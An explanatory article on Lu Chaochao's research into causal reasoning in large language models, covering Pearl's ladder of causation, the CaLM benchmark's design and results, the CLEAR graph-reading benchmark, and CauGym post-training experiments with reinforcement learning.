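# Lu Chaochao's research on causal reasoning in large language models

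## What counts as causal reasoning

Lu Chaochao (Chaochao Lu in his English-language papers) is a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory. His group studies whether large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason about cause and effect. A position paper by Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), *Towards AI-45° Law*, lists his affiliation as the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. According to his profile for SCAI, a Singapore government conference (*Chaochao LU*, 2025), he is Lead of Safe AI and earned his doctorate in the Machine Learning Group at Cambridge.

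In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, which presents the group's CaLM benchmark, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) ask how to tell whether a language model can reason causally, how to measure how well it does so, and how to improve it. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) address the question of improvement in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* Lu is the corresponding author of both papers. The group bases its definition of "causal reasoning" on the mathematical framework for causal questions developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

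### Graphs, functions and the ladder

Pearl's framework starts from the causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For example, a hospital might give a drug to some of its patients. The severity of a patient's illness affects both the chance of getting the drug and the chance of recovering, and the drug also affects recovery. The graph therefore has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → recovery, and treatment → recovery.

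The arrows carry no information about how large the effects are. A structural causal model (SCM) adds it, by giving each variable a function that sets its value from its direct causes and from chance:

- severity = f₁(U₁)
- treatment = f₂(severity, U₂)
- recovery = f₃(severity, treatment, U₃)

The U terms are background factors, which stand for everything outside the model. Chen and colleagues write the full model as M = ⟨U, V, F, P(u)⟩, where V is the set of variables that the model explains, F is the set of functions, and P(u) is a probability distribution over the background factors. Once the U terms have values, the functions determine the values of V.

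Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three rungs, which he calls the ladder of causation.

- **Association.** Do students who review more often get higher marks? The notation is P(Y = y | X = x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to be x. Watching is enough to answer it.
- **Intervention.** If I review every day, will my marks improve? The notation is P(Y = y | do(X = x)), the probability of y if someone sets X to x.
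- **Counterfactuals.** I reviewed and did well; would I have done well if I had gone to a party instead? Here Yₓ stands for the value that Y would have had if X had been x.

Chen and colleagues use much the same exam questions for the upper two rungs. Their example of association asks how often to review for an exam, which sounds more like a request for advice, and so like intervention. The rungs are easy to confuse in everyday wording. Chen and colleagues also add a rung 0, causal discovery, which is the task of working out which variables cause which.

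In an SCM, the do-operator do(X = x) replaces the function that normally sets X with the value x and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the hospital example, do(treatment = 1) means giving every patient the drug however ill they are, so the arrow from severity to treatment disappears.

A counterfactual takes more steps because the case already has an outcome. One uses what happened to infer the likely values of the U terms for that case, makes the change, and runs the functions again with the same U terms. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) therefore ties interventional questions to knowledge of the graph and counterfactual questions to knowledge of the functions.

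In general, one cannot answer questions on the higher rungs using only data from the bottom rung. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with a correlation of 0.791 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, both per capita. An SCM in which chocolate consumption leads to more laureates can fit these figures, and so can one in which national wealth increases both. In the second model, wealth is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts the association between them.

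### A drug that looks harmful

Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, 100 of them severely ill, and treats 100 of the 200. Doctors favour the sickest, so 80% of the treated patients are severely ill, compared with only 20% of the untreated.

| Recoveries | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 18 of 20 (0.9) | 40 of 80 (0.5) | 58 of 100 (0.58) |
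| Untreated | 64 of 80 (0.8) | 8 of 20 (0.4) | 72 of 100 (0.72) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones overall, but more often within each level of severity. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The treated group's overall recovery rate is lower because most of its patients have severe cases, while most untreated patients have mild ones.

Backdoor adjustment removes the distortion. A backdoor path is a route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment; here it is treatment ← severity → recovery. If a set of variables Z blocks every such path, and contains nothing that the treatment itself affects, then

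P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) has almost the same formula, with P(z | x) in place of P(z). So the whole correction lies in the weights. The raw rate for treated patients weights severity as it occurs among the treated, 80 to 20, while the adjusted rate weights it as it occurs in the hospital as a whole, 50 to 50:

- everyone treated: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
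- no one treated: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

The difference, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), is the average treatment effect (ATE). Here it is +0.10, whereas the difference between the raw rates was −0.14.

Whether to adjust depends on the causal graph, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the columns showed blood pressure a week after treatment, the drug had changed that blood pressure, and treatment and recovery were linked only through the drug's effects. Splitting the data by column would then hide part of the drug's effect, and the raw figure of −0.14 would be the right answer, even though the numbers in the table were the same.

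A correct answer to the sample ATE question in Chen and colleagues' paper doesn't show that a model can adjust for confounders. In the question, the chance of excellent fitness is 0.2598 for people who exercise little and 0.5314 for people who exercise a lot. The graph contains no confounder, so the model only has to subtract the second number from the first to get the answer, −0.2716.

### Treated patients, necessity and sufficiency

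The effect of the treatment on the treated (ETT) is the average effect among only the patients who got the drug, E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = 1), where Y₁ and Y₀ are a patient's outcomes with and without the drug. Of the 100 treated patients, 58 recovered. Without the drug, the 20 mild ones would have recovered at a rate of 0.8 and the 80 severe ones at 0.4, for a total of 16 + 32 = 48 recoveries. The ETT is 0.58 − 0.48 = +0.10.

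The ETT equals the ATE only because the drug adds 0.10 at both levels of severity. If it added 0.20 for severe patients and nothing for mild ones, the ATE would still be 0.10, but the ETT would be 0.16 because most of the treated patients are severe. A hospital needs the ETT to decide whether to keep its present policy and the ATE to decide whether to treat everybody.

The sign of an ETT is easy to misread because the formula subtracts the imagined outcome from the real one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, children of high-income parents have a 0.1112 chance of poor health and would have had a 0.2617 chance on a low income. The ETT is negative (−0.1505), even though poor health would have been more likely. A sample question in Chen, Chen and Lu seems to contain this error. The imagined change lowers the chance of the outcome from 0.4358 to 0.0511, but the printed answer to whether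 the outcome would have been more likely is "Yes".

Two further quantities concern responsibility for single outcomes. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment, P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Chen and colleagues connect PN to the legal "but-for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment, P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

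Recovery rates generally do not determine either number, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Among the 100 treated patients, 58 recovered and 48 would have recovered without the drug, but the rates do not determine how many patients are in both groups. If the drug never harms anyone, all 48 are among the 58 who recovered. The other 10 recovered because of the drug, so PN is 10/58, or about 0.17.

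The drug might also cure some patients and harm others. Of the 80 severe patients, 40 recover with it and 32 would recover without it, and these could be entirely different people. In that case, all 40 owe their recovery to the drug. At most 4 of the 20 mild patients could also owe their recovery to it, since only 4 would have failed to recover without it. PN could therefore be as high as 44/58, about 0.76. By the same reasoning, PS could be anywhere from 10/28 to 26/28, or 0.36 to 0.93. A perfect randomised trial would not narrow these ranges, because it also gives only recovery rates with and without the drug.

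For this reason CaLM's questions on PN and PS require an upper or lower bound, which is much harder for a language model to give than an answer to whether smoking causes cancer. In one question, the overall chance of a low salary is 0.0857, the chance for excellent performers is 0.0539, and the chance of both performing poorly and having a low salary is 0.0585. The lower bound on the probability that excellent performance would have been sufficient for a high salary is (0.0857 − 0.0539) / 0.0585 = 0.5436.

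### Recall or reasoning

A model might answer the smoking question without doing any of the above, and in 2023 researchers disagreed about how much of language models' apparent causal ability could be explained this way. Zečević and colleagues took the sceptical view that the models may be "causal parrots", because they train on text that already states causal conclusions. A scientist can learn that altitude lowers temperature by fitting a causal model to readings from cities and mountain ranges, but anyone can also learn it by reading Wikipedia.

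The paper formalizes this argument with a "meta SCM", a model whose variables are facts about another SCM. For example, a variable W could hold the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates. Anyone who observes W can infer that forcing people to eat more chocolate would leave the number of laureates unchanged, which correctly answers a rung-2 question from observation alone. Training text is full of such statements, so a system that learns only which words go together can still pick up causal answers.

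Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the fact was in the training data and repeating it was the best answer under the training objective. They did not prove this, and tested only whether models give correct answers. A proof would have to trace the causal facts behind the training text and show that these facts were the best answers by training loss. They consider both steps nearly infeasible.

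On 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B, B causes C; does A cause C?", OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%. A manual chain-of-thought prompt, which includes worked examples with written reasoning steps, raised GPT-3's score to 100%. It raised the other two to 75% and 80%, but those scores mean little because a model that always answered yes would get 75%. The newer GPT-4 got every chain right without that prompt, though the researchers suspected that its training data included the questions from an earlier version of their paper.

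One small result from the same paper fits the conjecture badly. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains built from invented words ("Quab", "Blaong", "Wahrg"). Its two errors in that experiment came on questions that included real-world concepts. GPT-4 could not have answered the invented-word questions by recalling facts about those words. Six two-step chains are thin evidence, and a model could have learned the pattern of such chains from text, but applying a learned pattern to new words is more than reciting a fact.

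Kıcıman and colleagues had published a more hopeful study the same year. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga, 2024) reports that the study found methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed the best existing causal algorithms in graph discovery and counterfactual inference. Zečević and colleagues replied that high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, a popular test made up of 108 pairs of variables, does not imply causal inference, because the models are given the names of the variables and not the measurements. They pointed to a pair linking the week of measurement to the protein content of cows' milk.

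The reply is right that naming a cause from its label is not inference from data. But few web pages can have stated the particular relation in the milk example, so a model that gets it right has probably drawn on something more general, such as the fact that milk cannot change the date.

The two camps were also partly measuring different things. Constantinou and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo only the variable labels from five case studies, and questionnaire respondents rated its causal graphs the most accurate, slightly ahead of graphs by domain experts. This task may require only recall, but recall is still useful. Combining GPT-4's output with algorithms that learn from data brought the algorithms' graphs closer to the experts'. On the other side, Constantinou and colleagues cite a study by Jin and colleagues in which 17 language models performed close to random on causal inference.

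A test can separate recall from reasoning only if it includes questions whose answers nobody has written down. CaLM includes many of these. Some of its graphs have nodes labelled only with letters, which Chen and colleagues chose partly to keep models from relying on memorised associations. Others have nodes with names like "kdns" and "jazt" and come with probabilities that a model has to use in calculations.

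## CaLM: a broad test of 28 language models

Questions like these make up a large part of CaLM, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2024. The dataset has 126,334 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers tested 28 language models on them, using nine styles of prompt, for a total of almost 39 million queries. The models came out between 2020 and 2023 and range from OpenAI's small ada to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so the scores below are a poor guide to current ones.

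### One question through the four modules

Chen and colleagues divide an evaluation into four modules: the causal target (what to test), the adaptation (how to prompt the model), the metric (how to score the answers) and the error (how to classify what went wrong). One of their questions shows how the modules fit together. In its graph, hours of study affect both a student's exam score and how much the student sleeps the night before. Exam score and sleep both affect performance in the course as a whole. The question states that 0.6782 of students study for few hours and 0.3218 for many, and gives these chances of an excellent performance:

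| | Not enough sleep | Enough sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Few hours of study | 0.5544 | 0.9356 |
| Many hours of study | 0.6374 | 0.9568 |

The model must determine whether changing sleep to "not enough" makes an excellent performance more likely, and give the average treatment effect (ATE) to four decimal places.

**Target.** A target consists of a causal task, a mode of presentation and a language. The task is itself defined by a rung of the ladder, a scenario such as ATE, and a dataset with its type of question. CaLM has 46 tasks in 21 scenarios, and each task comes in both languages, which makes 92 targets. In this one, hours of study confound the effect of sleep, so the model has to use backdoor adjustment:

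0.6782 × (0.5544 − 0.9356) + 0.3218 × (0.6374 − 0.9568) = −0.3613

The answer is therefore "no". This is much easier to work out than the number, because too little sleep lowers the chance in both rows, so the effect is negative whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues score yes/no answers and numbers as separate tasks.

**Adaptation.** The basic prompt contains only the question. Three others each add a short text: "let's think step by step", a description of the task, or a statement that the model is a helpful assistant for such tasks. Two prompts add one or three solved examples without reasoning, and the manual chain-of-thought prompt adds examples with the reasoning written out. The two adversarial prompts quote the model's first answer and ask the question again. One includes an instruction to ignore that answer, and the other includes a statement that it is wrong.

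CaLM uses seven metrics, and accuracy is the main one. Robustness is the share of answers that stay the same after an adversarial prompt, and volatility is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts. High robustness can be a bad sign. On the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS), some models reached 100% robustness because they gave the same wrong answers before and after the adversarial prompt.

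**Error.** Chen and colleagues list twelve types of error. They count five across the whole test: giving the same answer to every question, giving no answer, ignoring the required format, repeating or inventing questions, and switching language. They illustrate the other seven, which include calculation errors, contradictions and faulty reasoning, with individual cases. A model that answered "0.1234" to the sleep question might be giving that answer to every question. The prompt uses that number to show the answer format, and several models, including GPT-4, repeatedly copied it.

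One of the seven is "causal hallucination", which means mistaking a correlation for a causal relation. In the paper's example, Tom faints on a mountain and has swelling and redness on his arm. The question is whether there is a causal relationship between the two events. A model answers yes and explains that dehydration and heat exhaustion made him faint, which led to the swelling. The reference answer is no. An insect sting, for instance, could have caused both.

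### From random graphs to questions

The questions come in three modes. The natural mode uses everyday language, the symbolic mode describes graphs whose nodes are letters ("A causes B, B causes D"), and the mathematical mode requires a numerical answer. About 10% of the data comes from existing public datasets, all in the natural mode. Chen and colleagues generated the rest.

They first draw a random graph whose arrows run only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes, so no loops can form. For symbolic questions, they replace the numbers with letters and compute the correct answers with DoWhy and Ananke, two software packages for causal analysis.

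Questions with probabilities take more work. ChatGPT gives the nodes names, and each variable can be 0 or 1. The chance that a variable X equals 1 depends on the values v₁, v₂, … of its direct causes:

P(X = 1 | causes) = sigmoid(b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

Here b and the weights w are random numbers, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers choose the sign of each weight to fit common sense, so that, for example, studying raises marks. They then simulate 50,000 cases from each graph, calculate the probabilities from the results and insert them into a question template.

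The graphs also differ in how realistic they are. "Real" graphs have sensible names and relations, "fake" ones have nonsense names, and "random" ones have real names but arbitrary relations, such as appearance affecting air pressure.

### Scores and general findings

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in nine of the 21 scenarios, as an average over prompts and with the best prompt. The averages include the two adversarial prompts. "Chance" is the approximate score from random guessing.

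| Rung | Scenario | Answer required | Chance | GPT-4 average | GPT-4 best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cause and effect between two everyday events | yes/no or choice | 50% | 79.1% | 83.0% |
| 0 | Causal attribution (finding a node's causes in a lettered graph) | yes/no | 50% | 91.8% | 94.8%* |
| 1 | Correlation | yes/no | 50% | 59.1% | at most 68.0%† |
| 2 | Choosing what to adjust for | yes/no or choice | 33% | 71.6% | 75.1% |
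| 2 | ATE | yes/no and number | 17% | 54.8% | 92.8%* |
| 3 | Plain-language counterfactuals | yes/no or choice | 25–50% | 76.9% | 83.2%* |
| 3 | Effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) | yes/no and number | 17% | 40.9% | 89.9%* |
| 3 | PN | number | 0% | 14.5% | 50.2%* |
| 3 | PS | number | 0% | 12.6% | 46.8%* |

*\* With the manual chain-of-thought prompt. † The best score of any model, which Claude 2 achieved.*

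GPT-4 had the highest average in most scenarios. Its score of 91.8% on causal attribution is a little hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues did not balance the "yes" and "no" answers in that dataset, so a model that always gave the more common answer would have scored above 50%.

Accuracy fell towards zero as the causal reasoning became more complex. Chen and colleagues sorted the numerical questions on five kinds of effect into three levels. On the lowest level, the treatment doesn't affect the outcome, so the answer is zero. On the middle level, the treatment has an effect but there is nothing to adjust for. On the highest, the model has to adjust for a confounder. GPT-4 got more than 30% right on the middle level, but the five best models all scored close to zero on the highest, averaged over the nine prompts. The size of the graph mattered much less, but the test is weak on that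 point because the larger graphs came with more questions whose answer was zero.

When the adversarial prompts challenged an answer, models were more likely to change a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This is partly expected, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while changing a wrong number or option can produce another wrong one. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, seemed especially likely to change their answers when challenged. The RLHF-trained chat version of Meta's Llama 2 was considerably less robust than the three versions without that training.

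Chen and colleagues found that 26 of the 28 models gave the same answer to every question in at least one task. They counted a task if this happened with any one prompt, which is a loose criterion, and recorded 430 such cases, about a third of all pairings of model and task. The two exceptions were both versions of InternLM, which Shanghai AI Laboratory itself developed.

Models did better in English than in Chinese in almost 90% of scenarios. Chen and colleagues attribute this to English dominating the training data. Translation may also have contributed a little, since they translated the public datasets into Chinese by machine, followed by human annotation.

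Further training on data unrelated to causality seemed to help little. Models with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, beat models without it in only 13 of 21 scenarios, and by small margins. Models with both fine-tuning and RLHF did best in 18 of the 21. But this comparison is confounded, because that group includes GPT-4 and Claude 2, which also differ from the other models in size, data and release date. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing versions of a single model that differ only in their training.

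### Are higher rungs harder?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models do worse on the upper rungs. On average across all tasks, the models did best on causal discovery and worst on counterfactuals. But GPT-4 scored 76.9% on plain-language counterfactuals, which are on the top rung, and only 59.1% on correlation, the bottom rung of Pearl's original ladder.

The questions suggest why. One counterfactual question asks what would have happened if a woman who saw a fire had touched it, and the model only has to choose "She would have been burned" from four options. A correlation question gives a 74% chance that a husband sets an alarm, a 51% chance that he sets it and it rings, and a 9% chance that he doesn't set it and it rings. To find out whether the alarm is less likely to ring when he has set it, the model has to compare 0.51/0.74 (about 0.69) with 0.09/0.26 (about 0.35). CaLM classes this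 as a natural-mode question because the answer is "no", but it still requires arithmetic.

Higher rungs also have more numerical tasks. None of the 12 tasks on the two lowest rungs are numerical, compared with 4 of the 17 on intervention and 10 of the 17 on counterfactuals. No model averaged more than 30% in the mathematical mode, while GPT-4 averaged over 60% in each of the other two modes. Lower average scores on higher rungs could therefore come from the calculations, the causal reasoning or both. These causes are hardest to separate for PN and PS, because CaLM has no plain-language version of either and a model must calculate a bound exactly to get any credit.

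Comparing scenarios with the same format tests the ladder more fairly. ATE, on the intervention rung, and ETT, on the counterfactual rung, each have one yes/no task and two numerical ones. GPT-4 averaged 54.8% on ATE and 40.9% on ETT, so the higher rung was harder, but with the manual chain-of-thought prompt the gap shrank from 14 points to 3. CaLM's formulas for the two quantities are identical when there is nothing to adjust for, so much of the original gap may have come from the counterfactual wording.

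Arithmetic doesn't explain all the errors either. One scenario on the intervention rung involves no numbers. The model receives a lettered graph and is told which pairs of nodes share an unobserved confounder. It must then apply Pearl's theory to the graph's structure to decide whether observed data would be enough to work out a particular effect. GPT-4 reached only 59.0% with its best prompt, against 50% for guessing.

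### What the worked examples add

Worked examples raised GPT-4's score on ATE from an average of 54.8% to 92.8% and more than tripled its scores on PN and PS. Such large gains suggest that many of the original failures came from missing instructions, such as which formula to use when calculating a lower bound on PN to four decimal places.

Two answers in the paper illustrate this. In one, a model makes up its own formula for PN and gets 0.3219 when the upper bound is 1.0000. In the other, a model follows the layout of the reference solution almost line by line, uses the right formula and gets 0.1417 when the answer is 0.1416. Chen and colleagues list the second as a calculation error. Both answers count as wrong under exact-match scoring, though the second is off by only 0.0001.

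Some of the gain comes from format alone. Across all models, three solved examples without reasoning raised accuracy on ATE by 25.0 points over the basic prompt, slightly more than the 22.4 points from the manual chain-of-thought prompt. Solved examples show a model what an answer should look like, which matters because 44.5% of responses in the test broke the format instructions. On ETT, however, the manual chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy by 30.4 points, compared with 16.7 for the solved examples without reasoning. Adding only "Let's think step by step" did little, so the models needed the content of the examples, not just an instruction to reason.

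A model that succeeds with worked examples can apply a procedure to new numbers, but it may not be able to work out which procedure a question calls for, which is the harder part of causal reasoning in practice. In 2024, GPT-4 had trouble even with applying procedures, and still got about half of the PN and PS questions wrong with its best prompt.

The 92.8% on ATE probably also overstates how well GPT-4 handles confounding. Chen and colleagues report that its average accuracy across nine prompts was close to zero on the questions with confounders. If it had solved nine in ten of those questions with the manual chain-of-thought prompt, that prompt alone would have raised the average to about 10%. Most of its correct answers must therefore have come from easier questions.

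### Templates, contamination and recall

Chen and colleagues give several caveats. Their questions use similar templates across scenarios, which tests whether a model notices small differences in wording but makes the dataset less varied. Models may also have seen the public datasets during training (contamination). The team built 90% of the data themselves, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Some settings also suit some models better than others, so a poor score on CaLM doesn't necessarily mean a model is poor at causal reasoning. Claude 2, for instance, came second with five of the prompts but 24th of 28 when given three solved examples.

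CaLM tries to gauge contamination by comparing models' scores on public datasets with their scores on datasets made for the benchmark. On the intervention and counterfactual rungs, models scored higher on the public datasets, possibly because they had been trained on those questions. But all of CaLM's numerical tasks are in the new datasets, so the public questions may have been easier.

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), a group of Oxford statisticians, raise a more basic objection to tests of this kind. Their paper, *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, surveys 39 datasets and tasks and argues that models can probably solve many of them by retrieving knowledge. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from a model's parameters or the prompt, from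 "level-2" reasoning, which deduces causal knowledge that may be new.

The Oxford review criticises several public datasets that CaLM reuses, though it doesn't mention CaLM itself. One is e-CARE, a collection of questions about everyday causes and effects. In one question, the model has to pick the effect of "He analyzed the composition of the soil" from "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it". The review also objects to scoring explanations by how many words they share with a reference answer, since two sentences can make the same causal point in different words. CaLM uses e-CARE for its one task on writing explanations, and its accuracy scores include ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

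Yang and colleagues propose four criteria for a good benchmark. It should:

- be about interventions or counterfactuals and not just correlations;
- allow open-ended answers;
- let researchers add variables step by step;
- have answers that a model cannot look up.

CaLM does well on the first and third. It does poorly on the second because 31 of its 46 tasks use yes/no or multiple-choice questions, although 14 of the others require a number, which is hard to guess.

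CaLM provides some of the best evidence about recall for the fourth criterion. Three of the five strongest models on numerical questions (GPT-4, Claude 2 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003) did better on graphs with nonsense names than on realistic ones. Recalled facts can't explain their answers about the nonsense names, just as they can't explain GPT-4's answers about invented-word chains in *Causal Parrots*. But all five models did worse when the names were real and the relations arbitrary, so what they had learned about the world interfered with their reasoning about the graph.

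The questions begin with an instruction to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world. CLadder, an earlier dataset that CaLM also draws on, uses the same instruction. The Oxford group had warned that models might not follow it, and the drop in scores on the arbitrary graphs suggests that they often didn't.

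## Experiments on causal graphs and causal training

A wrong answer in CaLM can come from misreading the graph, choosing the wrong formula or making an arithmetic error. Two later papers from Lu's group help separate these errors. CLEAR, from June 2024, tests how well models read causal graphs, without involving probabilities. CauGym, from February 2026, trains models to calculate causal effects and then alters the questions to see what they have learned.

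### Reading a graph

It is hard to define what "understanding" a causal graph would mean for a language model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, instead ask how a model would behave if it did understand one. They look for four signs:

- It scores better than random guessing.
- Its results stay stable when the form of the question changes.
- It can use the definition of a causal concept correctly.
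- It does no better on a task than on the simpler tasks that the task depends on.

One graph in the paper has the arrows W → A, V → W, W → L, V → A and L → A. The model must say whether W ← V → A is a backdoor path from W to A. It is, because it starts with an arrow into W. CLEAR's templates also include a version in which the model must count the backdoor paths from W to A. There is only one, because the other two routes (W → A and W → L → A) start with arrows out of W. A model that understands backdoor paths should get both questions right.

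The benchmark has 2,808 questions on 20 tasks, which range from listing a graph's nodes to finding a valid set of variables to adjust for. The researchers tested six models, all of which beat guessing on average. GPT-4 got 60.5% right, and the other five scored around 40%.

The results on stability were worse. Accuracy varied by more than 35 percentage points between question types for Llama 2, InternLM2-Math and Google's Gemini Pro. Guessing explains some of this variation, since a guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and much less often on a counting question. The researchers acknowledge this problem but don't correct for it.

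To test whether models could use definitions, the researchers added one to the prompt in seven tasks that models had found hard. This helped GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, but not the other three models. On backdoor paths, GPT-4's score rose from 44.4% to 62.5%, while Gemini Pro's stayed at 31.9%. Gemini Pro scored 52.8% on the same task when given three solved examples, so it could pick up the pattern from examples even though it couldn't apply the written rule.

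Most models failed the dependence test. In one of the three sequences of tasks, finding an adjustment set requires recognising backdoor paths, which requires recognising simple patterns of three nodes. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored in the expected order on this sequence, and no model did on the other two. But the test used only yes/no questions, and each of these three tasks had only 24 of them. Each question was worth about four points, so two or three lucky guesses could have reversed the order.

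The researchers also measured which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. Mixtral's correct answer depended most on the arrow that mattered, while Llama 2's wrong answer depended little on any of the relevant arrows. They tested only one question, so the result is only an illustration.

### Training on calculated effects

Chen, Chen and Lu wanted to know whether post-training, which is further training of an already trained model, could make a model good at causal calculations. They built a dataset called CauGym for this purpose. (In the abstract of the version published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, Chen, Chen and Lu call it "CausalGym".)

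The training questions come from synthetic SCMs, which the researchers generated by CaLM's method, again with a mix of realistic, arbitrary and nonsense graphs. Four of the seven kinds of question ask for the ATE, the ETT, or bounds on PN and PS. The other three separate an effect into parts using a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. For instance, smoking might cause heart disease partly by raising blood pressure.

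- The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the effect of smoking with blood pressure fixed at a chosen level.
- The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of smoking with each person's blood pressure kept at what it would be if they didn't smoke.
- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of changing only blood pressure, from its level without smoking to its level with smoking.

In one NIE question from CaLM, kdns affects jazt, which affects ftog. Raising kdns increases the chance that jazt is high from 0.0687 to 0.2233. The chance that ftog is high is 0.9241 when jazt is high and 0.5564 when it is low. The NIE is therefore (0.2233 − 0.0687) × (0.9241 − 0.5564), or 0.0568.

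Chen, Chen and Lu compared three ways of training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example solutions, here written by the full-size DeepSeek-R1 from the step-by-step answers in the dataset. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed collection of good and bad solutions. One such method, DPO, makes the good solution in each pair more likely relative to the bad one, and another, KTO, does something similar without pairs.

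In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards it for correct final answers in the right format. PPO uses a second network to estimate how much better an attempt was than expected. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question. In simplified form, attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G),

where r is the reward and G is the number of attempts. If two of eight attempts are right and each earns a reward of 1, the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

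A model therefore needs some initial ability before GRPO can work. Chen, Chen and Lu gave their model a "cold start", a short round of SFT, before applying any of the methods. The table shows accuracy on CaLM's numerical questions.

| Model | All seven tasks | ATE | ETT | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 27.2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.6% |
| After cold start | 51.0% | 63.4% | 15.6% | 71.4% |
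| Cold start + SFT | 70.2% | 85.2% | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Cold start + DPO | 52.4% | 65.6% | 19.8% | 70.8% |
| Cold start + PPO | 92.1% | 97.2% | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| Cold start + GRPO | 93.5% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 55.4% | 84.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 57.0% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8% | 76.0% | 32.0% | 5.0% |

The cold start and GRPO together raised the score by 66.3 points over the original model. The paper's text gives this gain as 42.5 points, but the scores show that 42.5 is the gain over the cold-start model.

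About 85% of the improvement from the cold start came from PN and PS, where the original model had scored almost zero. The model probably just needed the formulas for the bounds, much as GPT-4 had needed worked examples in CaLM. Scores on ETT and NDE fell after the cold start and made large gains only with online training.

The comparison between methods isn't entirely even. Each used about 3,500 questions, but PPO and GRPO had the model attempt each one several times, which gave it much more practice. Still, GRPO also scored higher than SFT and DPO on CaLM for the four other models the researchers trained. It raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 29.6% to 91.6%, no better than the 14B model, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model from 21.3% to 86.1%. Mistral-7B reached only 51.1%.

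*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2026), a separate study whose first author is a different Lu, supports the idea that the starting model matters. In its tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning also generalised better than SFT, but only for some combinations of model size and training questions, and only if the model was already competent enough.

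### Changing the questions

A model could score 93.5% by learning which template goes with which formula. To check for this, Chen, Chen and Lu made five altered sets of 700 questions each. The group released the trained model on OpenCausaLab's *CauGym* page, which lists its scores for each task. The GRPO column below averages those scores.

| Change to the questions | Cold start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
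| Reworded | 47.0% | 62.2% | 88.0% |
| Reworded, with the name of the quantity left out | 33.9% | 39.5% | 90.2% |
| Adjustment for a confounder always required | 39.2% | 53.9% | 86.6% |
| Two irrelevant facts added | 50.1% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| Two necessary facts removed | 51.9% | 54.4% | 86.0% |

The second row is the most informative. CaLM's questions include a line specifying what to calculate, such as "Consider the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT)". Without that line, the SFT model lost 31 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 19.5, but the GRPO model lost only about 3. The GRPO model could usually work out from the wording which quantity the question was about, an ability that CaLM's worked examples had not tested.

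This ability depended on details of the training. When Chen, Chen and Lu removed the reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format, the model still scored 94.1% on CaLM but only 65.1% on questions without the name of the quantity. They call the decline marginal, which is true of most of the tests but not this one. A model trained only on questions with meaningful variable names scored 52.7%, so training on nonsense names seems to have helped a lot.

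The third row addresses CaLM's most striking failure, the near-zero scores on questions with confounders. One question asks how market demand affects stress, with work-life balance and physical health held fixed. Talent affects both market demand and, through the weather (the graph is an arbitrary one), stress. The model has to calculate the difference separately for people with low and high talent, and weight the results by how common each group is:

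0.6188 × (0.7671 − 0.8770) + 0.3812 × (0.7114 − 0.8610) = −0.1250

The GRPO model did well on most questions of this kind, including 97.6% on ATE, but managed only 57.2% on NDE. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 40.7%.

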